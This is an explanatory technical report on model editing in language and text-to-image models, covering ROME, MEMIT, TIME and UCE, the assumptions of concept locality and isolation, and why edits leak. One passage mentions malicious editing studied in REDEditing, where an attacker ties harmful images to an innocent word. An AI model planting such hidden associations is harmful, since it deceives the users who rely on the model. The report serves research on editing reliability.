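# Concept locality and concept isolation in model editing: two assumptions and how edits leak when they fail

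## What model editing is, and the two assumptions behind it

Model editing means changing a trained neural network's weights to alter its output for one chosen fact or concept, without full retraining. Researchers edit language models to correct or update a fact. They edit text-to-image models to change how an object looks or to stop the model from producing it.

It is hard to change only what one means to change. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-2-medium, a small language model (355 million parameters), so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. The edit worked, but once a prompt had mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and gave higher scores to words connected with Rome, such as "Vatican".

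Many editing methods rely on two assumptions, that everything belonging to a concept is in the part of the model they change and that this part is not used for any other concept. If both assumptions held exactly, an edit would change everything belonging to the target concept and nothing else.

### What an edit changes

Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training and applies to every input. The usual way to update them is fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. According to *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuning a large model can take a great deal of computing, and it alters the weights without constraint, so the model may fit the new examples too closely and lose earlier knowledge. Model editing is meant to make an equally lasting change with a much smaller intervention. For example, Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023),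 in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, altered 2.2% of the parameters of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, in about 0.4 seconds on a single graphics card.

Changing the prompt, by contrast, leaves the weights as they were. Someone who wants blue roses can ask for "blue roses", but the next person who asks for "roses" will still get red ones. Orgad and colleagues edited the model so that "roses" alone produced blue roses, for every user and every later prompt, while the poppies in "a poppy field" stayed red. Systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt also supply new information without altering what the model has stored. Wang and colleagues count methods that keep new facts in a memory attached to the model as editing too, but from here on, "model editing" covers only changes to the weights.

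### Keys and values

A language model represents text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Its attention layers move information between tokens. Its feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately, using two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into an intermediate one, and the second turns that into an output, which the model adds to the token's vector.

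Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the second matrix as a memory, with its input vector as the key and its output vector as the value. When the model processes "Space Needle", the matrix receives a particular key and returns a value that carries what the model has learned about the Space Needle, including that it stands in Seattle. This is one interpretation of the layer. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, describe a finer-grained one in which each neuron has its own key and value.

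Meng and colleagues built an editing method on the coarser reading and called it ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It first records the key that the model produces at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over a set of short random texts placed before the name. It then searches for a value that would make the model give the new answer. Finally it replaces the old matrix $W$ with a new one, $\hat{W}$, by solving

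$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Here $k_*$ and $v_*$ are the new key and value, and $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values already in the memory. The condition on the right inserts the new fact. The minimization on the left keeps the old memories as close as possible to what they were, as measured with statistics of keys collected from Wikipedia text. Because one matrix multiplies every key, the edit also partly changes the values returned for keys that resemble $k_*$, but it has little effect on a prompt that reaches the same fact through a very different key.

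Image models can be edited in a similar way. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the words of the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers use these vectors to guide what the picture shows. In each layer, every region of the unfinished image draws on the words that match it best. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes cross-attention as the mechanism that gives text tokens their visual meaning. Orgad and colleagues edit two matrices in these layers because both operate on the text alone. Their method, TIME, adjusts the matrices so that "roses" in "a pack of roses" gives nearly the same output as "roses" in "a pack of blue roses". A second term in the calculation keeps the new matrices close to the old ones.

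In this report, a key is always the vector that a weight matrix receives for a concept, and a value is the vector it returns. Meng and colleagues warn in a footnote that these terms are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" of attention layers. In a cross-attention layer, the key in this report's sense is the word's text vector. The attention literature's "key" and "value" are both outputs, one from each of the two matrices that TIME edits.

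### Concept locality and concept isolation

The target concept is the fact, object, style or idea that an edit is supposed to change. *Concept locality* is the assumption that the part of the model an edit changes holds everything belonging to that concept. When this assumption fails, the edit is incomplete. The target changes under some prompts, but its related facts, its attributes or indirect descriptions of it do not.

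*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) gives the example of editing a model to change the capital of France from Paris to Lyon. After a successful edit, the model would answer all related questions as if Lyon were the capital, but current methods do not achieve this. An edit can also fail to carry over when the same fact is stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues found that their model stored "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both took two edits.

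*Concept isolation* is the assumption that the part of the model that an edit changes is not used for any other concept. When this assumption fails, the edit leaks, meaning that it changes outputs it was not supposed to affect. Meng and colleagues show an example in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where they inserted the false statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. With two older editing methods, the edited model also said that the physicist Robert Millikan worked in medicine. With ROME, the model's output about Millikan's field did not change.

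Neither assumption implies the other. If a concept is stored in several places that serve nothing else, editing only one of them would be incomplete but would not affect other concepts. If it is stored in one place that it shares with similar concepts, an edit could be complete and still leak into them.

Suppose someone edits an image model so that cats come out green. The test set of Orgad and colleagues includes a similar edit for dogs, after which puppies, bulldogs and a pixel-art dog should be green, but cats, bunnies, hyenas, foxes and wolves should not. A version for cats might look like this.

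| Prompt | Intended picture | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| "a kitten" | A green kitten | The kitten has ordinary fur (incomplete edit) |
| "a small pet that purrs and chases mice" | A green cat | The cat has ordinary fur (incomplete edit) |
| "a tin of cat food" | An ordinary tin | The tin or the food is green (leakage) |
| "a lynx" | An ordinary lynx | The lynx is green (leakage) |
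| "a teapot" | An ordinary teapot | The teapot is green (leakage) |

Cat food shares a word with the target, and the lynx shares its shape and much of its biology. An edit could affect other concepts through either kind of overlap. A concept related to the target, like the lynx, is a *neighbour*, and an unrelated one, like the teapot, is a *control*.

The lynx example also shows that whether an edit has failed in either way depends on its intended scope. If "cat" was meant to cover the whole cat family, a green lynx is a success and an ordinary lynx means the edit is incomplete. Orgad and colleagues met this problem when they used TIME to reduce gender stereotypes in pictures of professions. Editing the model to show more women as software developers also made it show more women as CEOs. They called it debatable whether that effect was desirable, but said it made debiasing several professions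 at once harder to control.

Both failures also occur in *concept erasure*, which edits a text-to-image model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on versions of Stable Diffusion. After "vehicle" was erased, the model could still draw a car on request, and across six categories it produced the narrower concept more than 80% of the time after the broader one was erased. Erasure also spread to related concepts, as when erasing "red car" affected pictures of a red bus. When an erased concept returns under prompts that do not name it, this is called *indirect recovery*, and it counts as a failure of concept locality.

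Some papers also use "leakage" to describe incomplete edits. *ThinkEval* (2025), which has "knowledge leakage" in its full title, sets a strict standard for language models, calling an edit deep to *n* steps if no chain of up to *n* reasoning steps recovers the old fact from the model's remaining knowledge. In this report's terms, an edit that falls short of this standard is incomplete, but it has not necessarily leaked.

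### Where the two assumptions got their names

The two assumptions come from Wei, Pang and colleagues, who wrote in *Stable Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (February 2024) that earlier methods implicitly treat knowledge as "localized and isolated" within the model. They criticized three kinds of method: those that locate a fact and then edit it, such as ROME, those that add a memory, and those that train a second network to produce the edits. In their account, assuming that knowledge is localized leads to incomplete edits, and assuming that it is isolated leads to damage to other knowledge and to the model's general abilities. Their alternative, StableKE, trains the model on many rewordings and descriptions of the new fact, without selecting a location to edit.

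Wei and colleagues base their argument against the two assumptions mostly on other people's findings that both attention layers and feed-forward layers hold knowledge, and that editing the weights where a fact seems to be stored does not reliably work. Their own experiments compare models' answers after different kinds of editing, which can show that a method fails but not where in the network the knowledge was stored.

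The charge is also fairer for concept locality than for isolation. Meng and colleagues committed to something close to locality, which they called the localized factual association hypothesis, and set out to test it. But ROME includes a minimization to limit interference with other memories, which would be unnecessary if the edited place served a single fact. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) named the distributed nature of a network's representations as a reason why targeted edits are hard, and they trained their editor, MEND, with a penalty for changing the answers to unrelated questions. These methods seem to assume that the overlap between concepts is small enough to suppress, which is a weaker assumption than isolation but can still be wrong.

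In *REDEditing* (April 2025), Guo, Fu and colleagues extended the criticism to image models. They studied malicious editing, in which an attacker ties harmful images to an innocent word, and criticized an earlier method, EvilEdit. They argued that EvilEdit assumes the model stores concepts in isolation and so overlooks how concepts depend on one another. As a result, the edit doesn't spread to related concepts, and the images look unnatural. They also blamed the locality assumption for incomplete edits and for disturbing the images that the model makes from harmless prompts.

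Both papers connect the locality assumption with incomplete edits. They disagree about why edits damage outputs that should have stayed the same. Wei and colleagues attribute this damage to the isolation assumption, while Guo and colleagues attribute it to the locality assumption. Guo and colleagues also attribute to the isolation assumption the failure of a change to spread far enough, which looks much like incompleteness.

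Some of this disagreement comes from the word "isolated". Two concepts can be isolated in storage, so that no weights serve both, or isolated in meaning, so that a change to one calls for no change to the other. The location of the Louvre and the language spoken on the street outside it may well be stored in different weights, but they are related in meaning, because an edit that moves the museum to Rome should also change the language from French to Italian. Wei and colleagues describe the assumption as pieces of knowledge being independent of each other, which fits both senses. Guo and colleagues complain about unnatural pictures, which concerns meaning.

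The complaint about locality in *REDEditing* is harder to explain. Storing part of a concept outside the edited location does not by itself harm other concepts. It could lead to harm if the editor compensated by making a stronger edit or changing more layers, but the paper's introduction states the link without deriving it. The definitions above are therefore based on where concepts are stored. This report treats a target concept that persists elsewhere in the network as a problem of concept locality, and another concept that changes along with the target as a problem of concept isolation, whichever name the original paper used.

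### Locality as the name of a score

"Locality" is also the name of one of the three scores by which researchers usually judge an edit. *Reliability*, also called efficacy or accuracy, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the exact prompt used in the edit. *Generalization*, or generality, is the share of rephrased or closely related prompts that also get the new answer. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, an edit to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" should carry over to "Who is the UK PM?".

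The third score measures what the edit left alone. Wang and colleagues define it as the expected agreement between the edited model and the original on out-of-scope inputs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, \text{edited}(x_i) = \text{original}(x_i) \,\big]$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are $N$ prompts outside the scope of the edit. The square bracket equals 1 when the two models give the same output for a prompt and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average of these values. If the models agree on 80 prompts out of 100, the score is 0.8. The prompts have to be a sample because the full set outside an edit's scope is too large to run and may be infinite.

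*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025), *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) and *ROSE* (2026) call this score "locality". *ROSE* applies it to models that take images as well as text. Other papers call it "specificity". *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses both names, and on one of its two test sets it measures whether answers are still correct rather than whether they are unchanged. This report calls the score *specificity* from here on and uses "locality" only for the assumption.

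Orgad and colleagues evaluated TIME with the three scores on 104 edits to Stable Diffusion. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to decide what each picture showed.

| Score | Unedited model | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Generalization | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% |

The edits usually worked. The intended change appeared in about 70% of images from related prompts, compared with 94.7% for the unedited model when the prompt stated the change explicitly. The edits also altered many images that should have stayed the same. Orgad and colleagues could adjust how strongly the calculation kept the matrices close to their old values, but reducing one problem worsened the other. When they edited the model to put cows on a beach, a weak constraint put goats there too, while a strong one left the beach out of paintings of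 cows.

Despite its name, the "locality" score relates to concept isolation rather than concept locality. It falls when an edit changes anything outside its target, which concept isolation is supposed to rule out. It doesn't measure whether the edit reached the whole target, so a model could score 100% while still giving the old fact in response to every indirect description. Generalization is closer to a test of concept locality, but for language models it often tests little more than reworded questions. Wang and colleagues list a further score, *portability*, for facts that follow from the edit by reasoning, such as the party of a newly inserted president.

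Concept locality and concept isolation are claims about where a network stores what it knows, whereas specificity is a count of matching outputs on chosen prompts. The choice of prompts can decide the result. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2-medium with prompts about neighbouring subjects, counting how often the model still preferred the correct answer to the newly inserted one. The edited model got 72% of these prompts right and the unedited model 75%. When they placed the edited statement in front of each prompt, the edited model fell to 11%. The unedited model also fell, to 46%, so the longer prompts were harder in themselves, but the gap between the two models grew from about 3 points to about 35. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) similarly argues that some versions of the score stay high while the model's behaviour drifts.

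"Locality" has other uses too. Benz and colleagues use it to mean that an edit is confined to a small set of parameters, and use "specificity" for the requirement that only the target fact should change. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses "locality" to mean that an erasure mostly affects concepts close in meaning to the erased one. An erasure that damages every neighbouring concept and no control concepts would be local in that sense, even though it clearly leaks.

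A low specificity score is also not enough to identify the cause of the failure. In the Louvre example, the prompt mentions the Louvre, so it activates the edited key. The new value may be strong enough to affect the next sentence, even if the edited weights store nothing about Obama. *One Mask to Rule Them All* cites earlier work that attributes some specificity failures to edited models paying too much attention to the edited subject. This kind of leakage still affects anyone who uses the model, but it is weaker evidence against concept isolation than if Obama's birthplace changed under a prompt that didn't mention the Louvre.

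## The case that a concept can be edited on its own

Researchers developing the best-known editing methods had two reasons to think that precise edits were possible. They had evidence that a language model recalls a fact at a particular point in its computation, and a formula for changing what a weight matrix returns for one input while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible. The formula came from work on images. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used it on an older kind of image generator, for instance to replace church domes with spires. Closely related formulas underlie ROME and its successor MEMIT for language models, and TIME and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) for image models.

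### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng and colleagues used a method they called causal tracing to look for the point of recall in GPT-2 XL. They ran the model under three conditions on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its internal vector at every token and every layer.
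2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for the subject's name. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about and usually loses the right answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one token in one layer they put back the vector from the clean run. The model then continues from there without further interference.

If the right answer returns in the third run, the restored vector carried much of what the model needed. The vector's *indirect effect* is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the third run for each token and layer maps where recall happens.

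The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% across 1,000 facts that the model normally got right. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. The researchers then tested feed-forward and attention layers separately at that token, restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time because a single layer's output made almost no difference. Restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

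From these results they proposed that each feed-forward layer in the middle of the network receives a vector encoding the subject and adds some of the subject's properties to it. Attention in later layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold any fact, in which case an editor would need to change only one layer.

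They tested this idea with ROME by making edits at many combinations of layer and token. The edits worked best where the traces had been strongest, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Traces of two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), looked similar. The pattern is an average, though, and for "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows". Researchers also dispute whether a trace is a good guide to where to edit (see *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023).

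### A matrix as a memory

Knowing where to edit does not tell anyone what to change there. For that, Bau and colleagues went back to work from the 1970s in which a matrix serves as an associative memory. A matrix $W$ stores pairs of keys and values if multiplying it by a key $k_i$ returns roughly the right value $v_i$:

$$v_i \approx W k_i$$

The simplest case is a set of keys that all have length 1 and all stand at right angles to one another. The matrix can then be the sum of one term for each pair:

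$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

When this matrix multiplies the key $k_j$, each term for another pair contains the product $k_i^T k_j$, which is zero if the keys are at right angles, so only $v_j$ remains. Adding a term $v_* k_*^T$ stores a new pair without changing the old values, as long as $k_*$ is at right angles to all the old keys. Concept isolation would hold exactly in such a memory, even though every pair shares the same matrix.

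Keys with $N$ dimensions can point in at most $N$ directions that are all at right angles to each other. A memory with more than $N$ pairs has to use overlapping keys, so it generally returns approximate values. At best, it can minimize the total squared error over everything it stores.

### Deriving the edit

ROME treats the feed-forward matrix as a memory of this second kind. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already brought $W$ to the smallest possible error on its stored pairs. If the old keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the old values the columns of $V$, setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

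$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ should keep the same error as small as it can while also satisfying $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$. The standard way to minimize under such a condition is to add the condition to the quantity being minimized, multiplied by an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero now gives

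$$\hat{W} K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes $V$. This is fortunate, because nobody has a list of the values that training stored. With $C$ written for $KK^T$, what remains is $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and multiplying by the inverse of $C$ gives the edit:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then fixes the remaining unknown:

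$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

| Symbol | What it is | What it does in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| $W$, $\hat{W}$ | The matrix before and after the edit | |
| $k_*$ | The key of the subject being edited | Selects the input whose output should change |
| $v_*$ | The new value | Carries the new fact |
| $C$ | The old keys multiplied by their own transpose, a form of covariance | Records which directions the old keys use most |
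| $C^{-1}k_*$ | The new key, adjusted for the old ones | Sets which inputs respond to the edit |
| $\Lambda$ | The gap between the new value and the current one, rescaled | Sets what the edit adds to the output, and how much |

Because $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix could, minimizing the error on them is the same as minimizing the total change in the outputs for the old keys. The formula depends on the old keys only through $C$, so statistics about keys collected from sample text are enough to compute the edit.

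A small made-up example shows why the edit uses $C$. Suppose that keys consist of two numbers and values of one, that nine old keys are (1, 0) and a tenth is (0, 1), and that all ten return 0. The edit should make a new key, (1, 1), return 1. Without $C$, the edit would add (0.5, 0.5) to the matrix, and all ten old keys would return 0.5. With $C$, it adds (0.1, 0.9), because the inverse of $C$ moves the edit away from the direction most old keys share. The new key still returns 1, but the nine identical keys now return only 0.1 and the tenth returns 0.9. The total squared error on the old keys falls from 2.5 to 0.9.

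The same algebra gives the side effect on any other key $k$. Its value changes by a fraction of the change made to the target:

$$(\hat{W} - W)k = p\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad p = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured this fraction, the *interference coefficient*, in a range of language models. Where $p$ is zero, the other key returns exactly what it did before the edit.

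While searching for $v_*$, ROME also penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "[subject] is a", to preserve how the model describes the subject. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should still describe it as a tower.

### Many edits over several layers

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and it inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. Instead of forcing each new pair to be exact, MEMIT adds the squared errors on the new pairs to those on the old ones and minimizes the sum. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, to preserve old pairs and memorize new ones, with memorization as a strict condition in ROME and a soft one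 in MEMIT. The change to the matrix becomes

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and $R$ holds the gaps between the wanted values and the current ones. $C_0$ plays the part of $C$. It is the average of $kk^T$ over keys from sample text, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets how much the old memories count against the new. A typical $\lambda$ is 15,000.

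MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to feed-forward layers 3 to 8, each of which adds its output to the same running vector. For each new fact, MEMIT first finds a vector that would make the model give the new answer if it appeared at layer 8, at the last token of the subject. It then updates the layers in order. The update at layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, the update at layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT measures the vectors again after each update, because changing one layer alters what later layers receive. It spreads the edit this way because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes made edits more robust.

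### The same algebra in image models

TIME applies the same approach to cross-attention matrices, with a word's text vector, $c$, as the key. It looks for a new matrix that minimizes

$$\sum_i \|\hat{W}c_i - Wc_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\|\hat{W} - W\|^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the vector of a word in "a pack of roses" and $c_i^*$ is the vector of the same word in "a pack of blue roses". Orgad and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight on staying close to the old matrix, to 0.1 for most edits. This problem also has an exact solution, so the edit needs no training.

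TIME's second term protects every direction equally, whether or not the model's other concepts use it. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* identifies this as a weakness, since editing doctors to be female might also affect teachers. UCE therefore replaces the general term with a list of concepts to preserve:

$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|\hat{W}c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|\hat{W}c_j - Wc_j\|^2$$

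$E$ is the set of concepts to edit, each with a target output $v_i^*$, and $P$ is the preservation set, whose outputs should stay as they were. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The second sum in the right-hand bracket takes the place of $C$, but the editor chooses what goes into it. UCE becomes TIME if $P$ contains only the coordinate axes of the text space, scaled by $\lambda$, and MEMIT if $P$ contains a broad sample of everything the model has learned. In practice, UCE always adds the axes to $P$, because with too few preserved concepts the bracket might have no inverse.

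The choice of $v_i^*$ determines the kind of edit. To erase an artist's style, UCE gives the artist's name the output for "art". To suppress nudity, it gives "nudity" the output for an empty prompt. To balance the genders shown for a list of professions, it adjusts the professions in rounds and moves each one to the preservation set once it is balanced, so that later rounds do not disturb it.

### Why side effects should be small

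The derivation shows that side effects depend on $p$. A general reason to expect $p$ to be small for most pairs of concepts is that two directions chosen at random in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01, so an edit to one would barely affect the other.

The keys in a trained network are not random, but Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern among them. They measured the angle between each pair of keys for 128 subjects in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The raw keys showed no tendency to be perpendicular. Once the keys were rescaled by $C^{-1/2}$, as they are in the formula for $p$, the angles clustered around 90 degrees. Across the model families they studied, larger models tended to have smaller overlaps. Some pairs of keys still overlapped heavily.

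ROME's edit is a *rank-one* change to one matrix in one layer, meaning that it depends on a single direction of the input and has no effect on any part of the input perpendicular to it. This is a better reason to expect an isolated edit than the small number of parameters changed, which proponents also cite. TIME, for example, changes about 2% of an image model's parameters. But a small set of weights can affect every output, and every token passes through the matrix that ROME edits.

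Bau and colleagues compared the two restrictions. They edited a face generator so that more people smiled, and measured how much the rest of the picture changed on a scale where 0 means no visible difference. Retraining all the weights scored 0.40, and retraining one layer freely scored 0.30. Restricting the change in that layer to the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ lowered the score to 0.04. For the edit to church domes, the corresponding scores were 0.36, 0.29 and 0.02.

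### The original tests

These methods earned their reputation on tests from 2022 and 2023. The main one for language models was CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled for ROME. After each edit, they asked the model about neighbours of the subject that share its original answer. For example, after an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, the model should still say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. They counted the model as correct if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one.

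| Model and method | New answer to the exact prompt | New answer to a rewording | Right answer for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME lowered the score on neighbours by about 3 points in GPT-2 XL and 4 in GPT-J, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 38 and 73. MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once. Afterwards, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one on 98.9% of the exact prompts, and the score on neighbours fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. When Meng and colleagues inserted the same 10,000 facts with ROME, one after another, the scores on exact prompts, paraphrases and neighbours all ended near 50%.

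ROME appeared to have no side effects on zsRE, an older question-answering test. The model answered 24.2% of unrelated questions correctly both before and after the edit. Meng and colleagues warned against reading much into this result, because the test draws its unrelated questions from a huge range of facts, while an edit is most likely to affect neighbouring facts.

TIME likewise left the general quality of Stable Diffusion's images almost unchanged. For example, a standard score for how well images match their captions went from 31.24 to 30.88. But the drop in specificity reported earlier came from prompts closely related to the target.

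UCE did better on objects. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* reports erasing ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, without listing any other objects to preserve. A classifier recognized the erased object in 2.6% of the images generated from prompts for it, down from 78.2%. For the other nine objects, the rate was 79.8%, slightly higher than before. An earlier method based on fine-tuning lowered the rate for the other objects to 63.2%. But the ten objects included a fish, a church, a golf ball and a parachute, so the test mostly measured effects on unrelated objects.

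Artists' styles are closer to one another, which limited how many UCE could erase. With 1,000 artists divided between those to erase and those to preserve, UCE could erase 100 with little loss of general image quality, but the quality collapsed at 500. In the test on professions, where TIME had suffered from interference, UCE brought the average deviation from an equal gender split down from 0.67 to 0.22, while TIME brought it down to 0.44.

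Most of these tests examined a model after one edit or one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) later applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly to the same model, one fact at a time, and found that scores on neighbours declined steadily.

These methods are still in use. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* lists ROME's family of methods among the mainstream approaches. *PIU* (2026), a study of removing people's identities from image models, describes UCE as one of the strongest and most established methods for erasing concepts, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses it as a baseline for newer models.

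### What the builders claimed and what critics say they assumed

*The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023), a survey, says that ROME and similar methods depend on a "locality hypothesis" that had not been widely confirmed, so changing the chosen weights may also affect unrelated knowledge. *KLoB* (2023), a benchmark for methods that locate knowledge, defines the hypothesis as the claim that knowledge is stored mainly in a subset of a model's parameters.

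Such criticism fits concept locality better than concept isolation, as the formulas show. If no stored key overlapped with the target's, an editor would only need to add $v_* k_*^T$ to the matrix and subtract the old value. The matrix $C$ in ROME, the weight $\lambda$ in MEMIT and TIME, and the preservation set in UCE exist because keys do overlap. The papers also report leakage. Meng and colleagues found that some kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, were hard to change without affecting similar subjects. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* reports that erasing ten artists while leaving the remaining styles nearly untouched required a preservation set of at least 500 other artists.

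The builders did assume that limiting the total disturbance is enough. ROME and MEMIT minimize a sum of errors over all the old keys, and that sum can be small even when the error on one key is large. In the example with ten keys, using $C$ cut the total error by almost two thirds but nearly doubled the error on the tenth key, from 0.5 to 0.9. The same can happen to a neighbour whose key is close to the target's. UCE lets the editor protect such a neighbour by name, but only if the editor knows in advance which neighbours are at risk.

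## The case that overlapping concepts make leakage unavoidable

ROME, MEMIT and UCE limit leakage but don't eliminate it, and some researchers argue that no method could. If a layer holds more concepts than it has dimensions, their keys cannot all be at right angles to one another, so changing the layer's output for one concept will also change its output for others. This follows from linear algebra for a single weight matrix, but extending it to a whole network and the text or images it generates requires further assumptions.

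### What one edit does to another key

The interference coefficient sets how much of an edit to the key $k_e$ reaches another key $k_j$:

$$p = \frac{k_e^T C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}$$

At $p = 1$ the two concepts change together, and a negative $p$ pushes the other concept the opposite way.

Suppose each key is a pair of numbers, and an edit should raise the output for the key (1, 0) by 1. A neighbour has the key (0.8, 0.6), and an unrelated concept has the key (0, 1).

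| Key | Change without $C$ | Change with $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Edited concept (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Unrelated concept (0, 1) | 0 | −0.35 |
| Total squared error on the other two | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Without $C$, the edit adds (1, 0) to the matrix and leaves the unrelated concept unchanged. With $C$ built from all three keys, it adds (1, −0.35). The first number has to be 1 for the edit to work, so only the second can vary. Lowering it reduces the error on the neighbour but adds error on the unrelated concept, and −0.35 minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Using $C$ therefore reduces the total damage but makes the edit leak into the unrelated concept.

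The third key makes a clean edit impossible, because two dimensions don't leave enough freedom to satisfy three conditions. With only the edited key and its neighbour, the edit could add (1, −1.33) and leave the neighbour's output unchanged, even though the two keys overlap.

The same reasoning gives an exact figure for any number of keys. Write $h$ for $k_e^TC^{-1}k_e$, the denominator of $p$. If $C$ is the sum of $k_jk_j^T$ over all the keys, then

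$$\sum_j (k_e^TC^{-1}k_j)^2 = k_e^TC^{-1}\,C\,C^{-1}k_e = h$$

Dividing by $h^2$ turns the left side into the sum of $p^2$ over all keys. The edited key contributes 1 to that sum, so the others contribute

$$\sum_{j \neq e} p^2 = \frac{1}{h} - 1$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.68 and the sum is 0.47, as in the table. ROME's formula minimizes this sum, so no other change to the same matrix can insert the new value in full and give a smaller sum.

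For $n$ keys that use all $d$ dimensions, the values of $h$ add up to $d$, so their average is $d/n$ and the average total of $p^2$ is at least $n/d - 1$. With twice as many keys as dimensions, the squared fractions add up to at least 1 on average. A total of 1 could mean that an edit makes the full change to one other concept, or 1% of the change to each of ten thousand.

### More features than dimensions

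This floor matters only if real models represent more features than their layers have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks built for the purpose, but left open how closely those networks resemble real models.

A network can store more features by letting them overlap, and this causes few errors if the features rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features that share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present, the other two register as negative, and discarding negative values recovers the right answer exactly. The arrangement fails only when several features occur together. If all three are equally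 strong, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were present.

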